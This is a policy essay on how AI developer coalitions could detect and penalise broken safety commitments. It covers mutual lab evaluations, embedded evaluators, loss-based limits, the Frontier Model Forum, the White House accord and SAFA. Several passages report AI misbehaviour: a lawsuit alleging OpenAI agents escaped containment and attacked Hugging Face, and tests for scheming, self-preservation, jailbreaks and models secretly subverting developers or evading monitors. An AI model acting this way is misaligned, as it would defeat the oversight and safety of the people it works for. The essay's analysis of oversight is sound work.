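In an earlier version, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, teams could punish any unsafe rival. Han and colleagues note that this can suppress risk-taking even in the low-risk region, where taking risks benefits both teams. They therefore let teams choose whether to promise safety, and penalised only those that broke the promise. Punishing a cheater slowed both the cheater and the punisher.

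With this option, unsafe teams that made no promise prevailed at low risk. Teams that promised safety and punished cheaters prevailed in the lower part of the middle region, and safe teams that made no promise prevailed at higher risks. But when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheater, some teams that made false promises survived. Some teams also kept their promises but never punished anyone, which makes them second-order free riders.

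Han and colleagues got similar results when an outside institution imposed the penalty. But their model makes punishment automatic and leaves out the institution's costs, so it does not explain why a real institution would act. The model also counts only the teams' winnings, and risk-taking would be desirable in fewer cases if it included harm to the public. Teams that promise safety and punish cheaters also become unsafe when a rival refuses to commit. In the model this puts pressure on the rival, but among real developers it would add to the danger for everyone.

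The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most existing models focus on winner-takes-all races and suggests studying other arrangements, such as groups of laboratories that share safety tests. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested an AI race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between slow, safe steps and faster, unsafe ones. The maximum chance of a private setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

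Participants made unsafe choices about as often at 60 percent as at 90 percent. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. Participants who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns come from exploratory analyses of a game with small stakes, but they cast doubt on the simple version of p × L > c. A larger expected loss may change behaviour less than seeing a rival break the rules and get ahead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extended the game to more than two companies and had language models play it. The models adopted more extreme policies than people did, so they are a doubtful substitute for human players.

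Rivals may sometimes restrain themselves without a formal penalty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what current safety measures can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. At low risk the firms race, and at high risk they slow down to let safety catch up. At intermediate risk, either behaviour can sustain itself. A coalition could help in this intermediate case, even without a host, by giving each firm reason to expect the other to slow down too.

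For example, suppose that racing together raises each firm's profits by 10 percent a year and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If racing carried a risk of disaster above about 5 percent a year, two evenly matched firms at the limit of what is safe would both prefer slowing down to racing. But each firm must be able to see what the other is doing. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms in their model hide new capabilities until deployment, restraint became harder to sustain, because a longer delay let a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival could respond.

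## Detecting broken commitments through mutual and outside evaluation

A coalition cannot measure safety work as directly as a pea plant detects the nitrogen its root bacteria supply, so evaluators depend on indirect evidence. If a company promises not to release a model that fails certain safety tests, only its conduct after a model fails shows whether it kept the promise, and outsiders seldom see that conduct.

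| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | What the company promised | The company can keep the text and drop the work |
| Test results | How a model behaved in chosen situations | The model may behave differently outside the test |
| Observed conduct | What the company did when a test went badly | The company controls most of the records |

Tests of a finished model also come too late for some risks. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for more than two days (summarised in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could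 not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for developers and wants deeper access to them, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing supports it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators have much to verify yet. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that others could check, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on a safety benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on that benchmark.

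Unreliable measurement weakens penalties in two ways. It lets violators escape, which lowers p in the condition p × L > c, and it also leads to false accusations. If f is the chance that evaluators wrongly accuse a developer that kept its commitment, the condition becomes

(p − f) × L > c.

In the earlier example, a delay cost a developer $60 million, and with a 50 percent chance of detection the penalty had to exceed $120 million. If evaluators also falsely accuse 20 percent of compliant developers, the penalty must exceed $200 million, and at 40 percent it must exceed $600 million. Once the rate of false accusations equals the rate of detection, no penalty works, because a developer is equally likely to be penalized whether it keeps or breaks the commitment.

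### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI laboratories. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. All the models were already publicly available, and OpenAI accessed Anthropic's through a public API. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would otherwise have blocked the tests.

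| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Following a developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them | Slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the rest |
| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training | Less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Refused as many as 70 percent of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and made more errors |
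| Avoiding deceptive scheming | Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3, and Opus 4 did worse |

In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the developer's message and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 kept the secret every time. A jailbreak test showed how false accusations can arise, because the software that graded the answers made mistakes. Once OpenAI allowed for those mistakes, the Claude models did about as well as o3 in that scenario.

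PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic tested for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, cooperation with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, among other things. Anthropic found no model seriously misaligned. The summary *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) mentions detailed instructions for making drugs as an example of such help.

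OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions. Each company knew its own models far better than the other's, and the tests used deliberately difficult situations, so they don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Some of OpenAI's attacks came from people who had been trying to break OpenAI's own models, so those attacks may have missed weaknesses particular to Claude.

For a coalition, the larger limitation is that each company tested only the other's products. Through API access, each could see how the other's models answered, but not what happened during training, how the other company used more capable models internally, or whether anyone overruled a safety team. Either company could have broken a promise about any of these without the other noticing. The results also came too late to influence the release of the tested models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before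 it published the results.

Other comparisons have covered more developers without having them test each other. Anthropic reports that participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab wrote more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI often responded very differently from one another. The other three companies did not test Anthropic's models in return.

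### Rivals as judges

Rival developers know where models tend to fail because their own have failed in similar ways. They also think of different tests. OpenAI, for example, found it useful that Anthropic had tested for whistleblowing and other unusual behaviour outside OpenAI's own priorities. And a rival has a commercial motive to find faults, which a company's own testers may lack.

Companies could lose their motive to expose each other's faults if they test each other every year. Suppose a company gains 4 by exposing a serious fault in a rival's model and loses 6 when its own fault is exposed. In a single round, each company does better by exposing the other, but if both do so, each loses 2. Over many rounds, each may prefer to write mild reports as long as the other does the same, since both then end up at 0. Repeated dealings help partners cooperate, but here they would help companies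 understate serious faults, against the public interest.

The 2025 results are some evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI were honest. Anthropic reported that a competitor's model was better aligned than its own flagship, and OpenAI reported that Claude beat its models at following developers' instructions. Each company also published unflattering findings about the other. But readers cannot know whether either company left out anything worse.

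Trade secrets are a harder problem. To check whether a competitor delayed a model for safety reasons, a company would need to see its internal tests, training plans and release schedule, which are among the secrets competitors most want. A company could also publicise a rival's fault just before launching its own product. Rivals are therefore better suited to testing finished models than to inspecting each other's conduct. OpenAI nevertheless argued after the exercise that AI laboratories must continue to hold each other accountable, and rivals can do some of this with only the access a customer has.

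### Inspectors inside the company

An assessor that does not sell AI models can see more of a developer's work without gaining a commercial advantage. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out holding shares in the company they assess. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

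EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish, as Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR had been working at Anthropic since August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's first assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

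In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is reasonable for a company worried about an AI race, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. METR was at least free to reveal that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the missing material affected the conclusions.

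Access to private documents let METR compare them with Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, which put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. From the private data, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

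This shows what an inspector can add, although it does not show that Anthropic broke a commitment. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but a company that has promised to act at a set level has a reason to describe a borderline figure as below it. Someone who sees only the public report cannot tell that the figure is borderline. METR's reviews may also lead to corrections without any penalty. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) published an updated review in May and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

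OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic did. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

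Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, have disclosed their terms in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch bad behaviour |
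| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, data and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits | None announced | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

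The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because developers may use their most capable models internally long before release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report. This helps if the committee acts on the report, but the public and other developers will see only the part about released models.

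The rule about staff may also cause difficulties for Apollo Research. If an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning, Apollo must find documents to support the claim or ask OpenAI to confirm it. The rule protects OpenAI from having rumours published about it, and Apollo can announce that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But many broken commitments might leave little evidence beyond employees' memories. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the arrangement.

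The programme tested whether OpenAI would keep an earlier promise. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, though it may have met the weaker promise of outside evaluation in the White House accord. OpenAI could still keep Altman's promise later, since it and Transluce intend to arrange broader access in early 2027. Outsiders noticed the shortfall within days because both the pledge and the programme's terms were public, which is rarely true of promises about training or internal use.

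In all these arrangements, the developer controls something the inspector needs. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access, and Anthropic chose its evaluators. An inspector that publishes harsh findings therefore risks losing access. A legume is in the opposite position, because it controls the carbon its bacteria need. An inspector that declines payment removes one source of pressure but gains no leverage. A coalition could give inspectors leverage by choosing them itself, paying them from members' fees and making access a condition of membership.

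### Scoring promises from public evidence

Most outsiders will never have inside access to AI companies, so some grade the companies on what they disclose. In 2025, researchers did this for the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. It also surveys companies, asking among other things whether outsiders tested a particular model before its release and, if so, who they were and which risks they covered.

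OpenAI answered that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped test its o3 model. Assessors had received early versions as well as candidates for the final release. A grader could confirm this by asking those organisations. OpenAI added that it reports their findings "where possible and relevant", so a grader cannot score any findings it left out.

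A score that counts a commitment as broken unless the company publishes evidence of keeping it can rank companies in the wrong order. If company A keeps 8 of 10 commitments but publishes evidence for only 5, and company B keeps 6 and publishes evidence for all 6, A scores 50 percent and B scores 60. The argument for treating silence as failure is that it gives companies a reason to publish, and that companies have often promised openness too. The method works well enough for informing the public, but it is a poor basis for expelling a member, because A has kept more of its promises than B.

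Another difficulty is that if all commitments count equally towards a total score, a company can make up for breaking a hard one by completing easy paperwork. For example, a company that keeps nine easy promises but breaks a promise to stop training at a certain level of danger scores 90 percent.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors instead try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Its OpenAI pilot has four such claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One clear case of attempted subversion in OpenAI's internal records would refute the third claim. The second is harder to settle, because when tests find no subversion, a developer and its critics can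 still disagree about whether the tests were strong.

Specific claims would answer part of Cotra's complaint that companies say little that anyone can check. But a company that chooses its own claims may choose those it expects to pass. If every coalition member had to make the same claims, assessors could compare members, and one that refused to make a claim would stand out.

### A yardstick that developers can move

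In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by how well they predict text, a measure that seems to avoid these judgements (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would agree on limits based partly on this measure, and would not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, an AI model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in an enormous collection of writing and code. A test then records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), so it falls as prediction improves, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI runs this test on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for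 GPT-3.5 and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, partly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. The table uses figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) to compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

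| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost equal loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

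Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier for such models (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If this held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks the slowdown might be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

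Developers can also change how loss is measured. Suppose a model has a total loss of 240 on a passage of code. Splitting the passage into 240 tokens gives a loss of 1.00 per token, while splitting it into 200 longer tokens gives 1.20, although the model predicts the passage equally well. Since a lower loss brings a developer closer to the limit, longer tokens would make its model look safer. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but a developer could still raise its loss by choosing a harder test passage. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that some readers wondered whether the published figures allow for this.

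Each company currently measures loss on its own code. Kaplan points out that readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A shared loss limit of, say, 0.70 would mean something different at each company. An outside evaluator could solve this by testing every model on the same secret passage, if developers gave it access to the models right after pretraining.

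Unlike the bacterial flagella in Sharp and Foster's example, a model's loss is easy to disguise when a limit is based on it. Developers ordinarily want to show that their models are capable, and they cannot easily make a weak model score well. A developer near a limit, however, would benefit from making its model look weaker, which is easy to do.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers would find it harder to manipulate all of these at once, but they would also have more to argue about. His post also mentions embedded evaluators and independent testers, and suggests that scrutiny by regulators might deter gaming. Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* reports that Pachocki had argued in September for mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international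 bodies would enforce.

Under the proposed commitment, developers could pass a capability limit once their ability to monitor AI had reached a milestone. Even a perfect measure of capability would therefore not be enough, because someone would also have to judge whether a developer had reached that milestone. A company eager to continue would have an incentive to judge its own monitoring adequate.

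The two posts do show that rivals can get each other to disclose more. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and described this as responding in kind. Neither company was legally required to publish.

### Joint reports and shared blame

A pea penalises a mixed nodule as a whole, which partly protects the cheaters inside it. An evaluator that reports on several developers together can protect a cheater in the same way. Suppose four developers each score 90 on some measure of safety work, and one then falls to 30. The average drops only to 75, which looks like a modest decline across the industry.

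The penalty spreads in the same way. Suppose evaluators are certain to notice when the developer skips a delay to save $60 million. A penalty aimed at that developer alone would have to exceed $60 million to deter it. If customers and regulators blame all four companies equally, the total penalty must exceed $240 million, and each of the three that kept their commitments also loses more than $60 million. Those three would have good reason to leave the coalition or stop bearing the cost of their own safety work.

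METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. This compares well with its later assessment of Anthropic alone. Companies may be more open when they do not expect to be singled out, although the later assessment also covered Anthropic's rate of progress, which is more commercially sensitive.

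The mutual tests of 2025 instead reported results for each model by name, so readers could see that o3 resisted misuse better than GPT-4.1. Naming companies lets others penalise the right one, but may make companies less willing to give evaluators access. A coalition could require access as a condition of membership, publish findings about the group as a whole, and give the results for each company only to its members. Members would then know which company to penalise, but the public could not tell whether they had penalised it.

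## Expulsion and other penalties

An evaluator's finding that a company has broken a commitment deters nobody unless it has bad consequences for the company. A coalition can withdraw only what it provides, so an expelled member loses only the benefits of membership. Coalitions of AI developers currently provide fairly little. They could offer more, but American competition law makes it risky for a group of rivals to control something developers need and then deny it to a competitor.

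### What the Frontier Model Forum could withdraw

The Frontier Model Forum publishes rules for joining but apparently none for removing a member, and its mission and membership pages don't mention suspension or expulsion. Its bylaws may allow both, as trade associations' bylaws often do, and failing to meet the admission criteria could be grounds for either. The Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) states these criteria in the present tense ("Member firms must have a track record of safety"), which suggests that members must keep meeting them. No suspension or expulsion has become public, and all six companies known to have joined are still members.

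An operating board of members' representatives oversees the Frontier Model Forum, so competitors would probably judge an accused company. If Anthropic were accused and abstained, five companies would vote, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, own part of Anthropic. Microsoft would have the same conflict of interest in a vote on OpenAI. Most of the representatives named in the annual report work in policy or public affairs. They are well placed to predict how journalists and legislators would see an expulsion, but they would need help to judge whether a safety test was adequate.

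An expelled company could no longer help write the Forum's guidance, but it could still read much of it. For example, in late 2026 the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the method scores how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easily attackers can find and use it. Anyone can use the method, and outsiders can suggest changes until 21 December.

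### Information as a club good

Shared information is probably the most valuable thing the Frontier Model Forum could withhold. Only member firms take part in the exchange they agreed to in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The exchange covers flaws such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. Before the agreement, the Forum had put researchers at different companies in touch when Anthropic was about to publish several jailbreaks.

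By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures. They had also developed test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum has not published how much each company contributes. Sharing is voluntary, so a member could presumably receive warnings for years while offering few of its own.

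Suppose each of the Forum's six members discovers ten serious flaws a year that also affect the others' models, and warns the other five. Each member then receives 50 warnings a year. An expelled member would lose all 50, and the five remaining members would lose ten each, also 50 in total. A pea plant gives up almost nothing when it starves an idle nodule, but the Forum's remaining members would lose as many warnings as they withheld. The expelled company's customers would also be using a model with flaws that competitors had found without telling its developer.

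Information about distillation may be a better source of leverage. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defines distillation as prompting one AI model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for another. A company that distils a leading model gets some of the benefit of the research behind it without paying for that work or joining a coalition. The company can also leave out the original model's safeguards.

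OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors' attempts to distil their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter. Shared warnings help because a customer blocked by one developer can open an account with another. An expelled developer that stopped receiving them might become the easiest target. Few other losses from expulsion would threaten its profits so directly. But withholding the warnings could undermine safety by helping companies outside the coalition acquire the expelled developer's capabilities.

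The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This could make everyone's models safer, but the more the Forum shares with outsiders, the less a member loses by leaving or being expelled. A coalition that cares about safety still has good reasons to share its most useful information. It could preserve the threat of expulsion by reserving commercially useful information, such as warnings about distillation, for members while sharing urgent safety information with everyone.

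### Commitments that are "morally binding"

The White House accord of September 2026, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, has no membership to revoke. Six companies signed it after a meeting with President Trump. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. The controls are supposed to track a model's capabilities and alignment and stop it from hacking into computer systems.

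The accord originally set no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on the following deadlines with the administration's AI task force in early December. SpaceX has replaced xAI, which it owns, in the list of companies.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a plan and timetable | 31 December 2026 |
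| Technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal monitoring | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent audits | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Most of these steps are easy to check, which improves on a general promise to be careful. But a company can meet the December audit deadline just by signing a contract, because the agreement sets no date for the auditor to finish. The board meeting is only an aim. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone had examined a model.

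Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Trump did say that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball points out that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The omission matters because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to matter to customers.

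It is not even clear whether the new deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, while Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, still calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions open.

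The government may have more leverage than the accord gives it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and says the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If officials can already delay a release informally, a company has a reason to please them whatever the accord's terms. This pressure can be strong, but companies can't easily predict it, and officials may use it to reward political loyalty as readily as careful testing.

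The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are further from having a penalty. They grew out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations, drafted them. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles include keeping AI under human control, protecting the environment and making models "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Honesty "by design" is also hard to enforce, because a company and its critics could disagree about almost any example.

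### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, would come closer to having something to enforce. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar organisation in a July 2026 essay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he wanted an American body to test the most powerful systems before their release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need skilled staff and large amounts of computing power.

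Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an AI safety standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

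Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, recounts The Information's later reporting, which attributes the stalled order to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the proposed body.

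SAFA's planned functions leave its powers largely undefined.

| Planned function | What its founders have yet to settle |
|---|---|
| Support outside testing before release | Whether SAFA will run tests itself |
| Set rules for reporting safety and security incidents | What happens to a company that hides one |
| Specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments | Who decides that a company has broken one |
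| Certify independent auditors | Whether companies must use certified auditors |

The third function is the most directly relevant to broken promises. A company that has promised to test for "severe risks" can later argue about which risks count and how much testing is enough. A common definition would remove some of these excuses, even if SAFA could only publish it.

Testing is more contentious because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of it. Some members of SAFA's working group think the centre lacks the resources to keep up with frontier models and want to add more tests to its work. Others might reasonably worry about paying twice for the same tests, or about companies choosing whichever tester is easier to satisfy. The working group has not decided how the two bodies would divide the testing.

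SAFA also has not settled who would belong. Li reports that the first round of assessments probably won't cover Meta or many developers of open models, which other people can download and modify. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models passed a capability threshold that SAFA would set. A high threshold would leave out developers whose models may still be dangerous, but lowering it would subject small companies to rules that their largest competitors had written.

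SAFA would also need rules for conflicts of interest among its leaders. The people under consideration for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the former White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar, METR's chief executive Beth Barnes and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, though not all of them had been approached. Barnes and Christiano know the technical questions well, but Barnes's organisation evaluates several of the companies, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

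Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to these companies deciding who writes them. Another critic, who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, told The Information that companies and governments sometimes respond to public worry by creating an organisation without solving the underlying problem. This second criticism would apply to an authority that had no powers, but Gomez's objection would become more serious if the authority had strong ones.

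By early December the founders had apparently not announced SAFA's launch. The White House deadlines have overtaken part of the plan by requiring signatories to hire auditors by 31 December, probably before SAFA has certified any. If those first contracts become the norm, SAFA may find it harder to persuade companies to accept stricter auditors later.

### Why expulsion from FINRA hurts

Unlike its would-be imitator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can force a firm to stop dealing with the public by expelling it, because the US Securities Exchange Act requires nearly every brokerage with public customers to be a member. FINRA can also bar individuals, whom its members then may not employ, so a barred broker can't simply move to a laxer brokerage.

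FINRA's investigators can demand documents and testimony. Most cases end in a settlement. The losing side in a hearing can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it, and finally to a court. Penalties include fines, repayments to customers, suspension and, in the most severe cases, expulsion. The severe penalties help enforce the mild ones, since FINRA can suspend a firm that doesn't pay its fine. Someone who refuses to answer its investigators at all can normally expect to be barred from the industry, so hiding evidence may bring as severe a penalty as the original offence.

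In 2018, for example, FINRA expelled 16 of its roughly 3,600 member firms, or fewer than one in 200. It also barred 386 people, imposed about $61 million in fines and ordered $25.5 million in repayments to customers. In 2021 it imposed its largest penalty up to then, fining the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordering about $12.6 million in repayments. It did not expel Robinhood, which had millions of customers.

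FINRA has thousands of members, so it can put one firm out of business without much effect on the supply of brokerage services, much as a pea plant with 183 nodules can do without one of them. If the Frontier Model Forum expelled one member, it would lose a sixth of its membership and perhaps a larger share of its influence over the technology. Even with FINRA's legal powers, a coalition this small would probably be less willing to expel a member.

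Brokers did not have to belong to a brokers' association until 1983, when Congress made membership compulsory. The Maloney Act of 1938 had allowed them to form self-regulating associations under the SEC's supervision. It also let an association forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that brokers gave one another. FINRA's predecessor, founded in 1939, adopted such a rule. Outsiders could still trade with members, but only on the same terms as the public, which made much of the business unprofitable.

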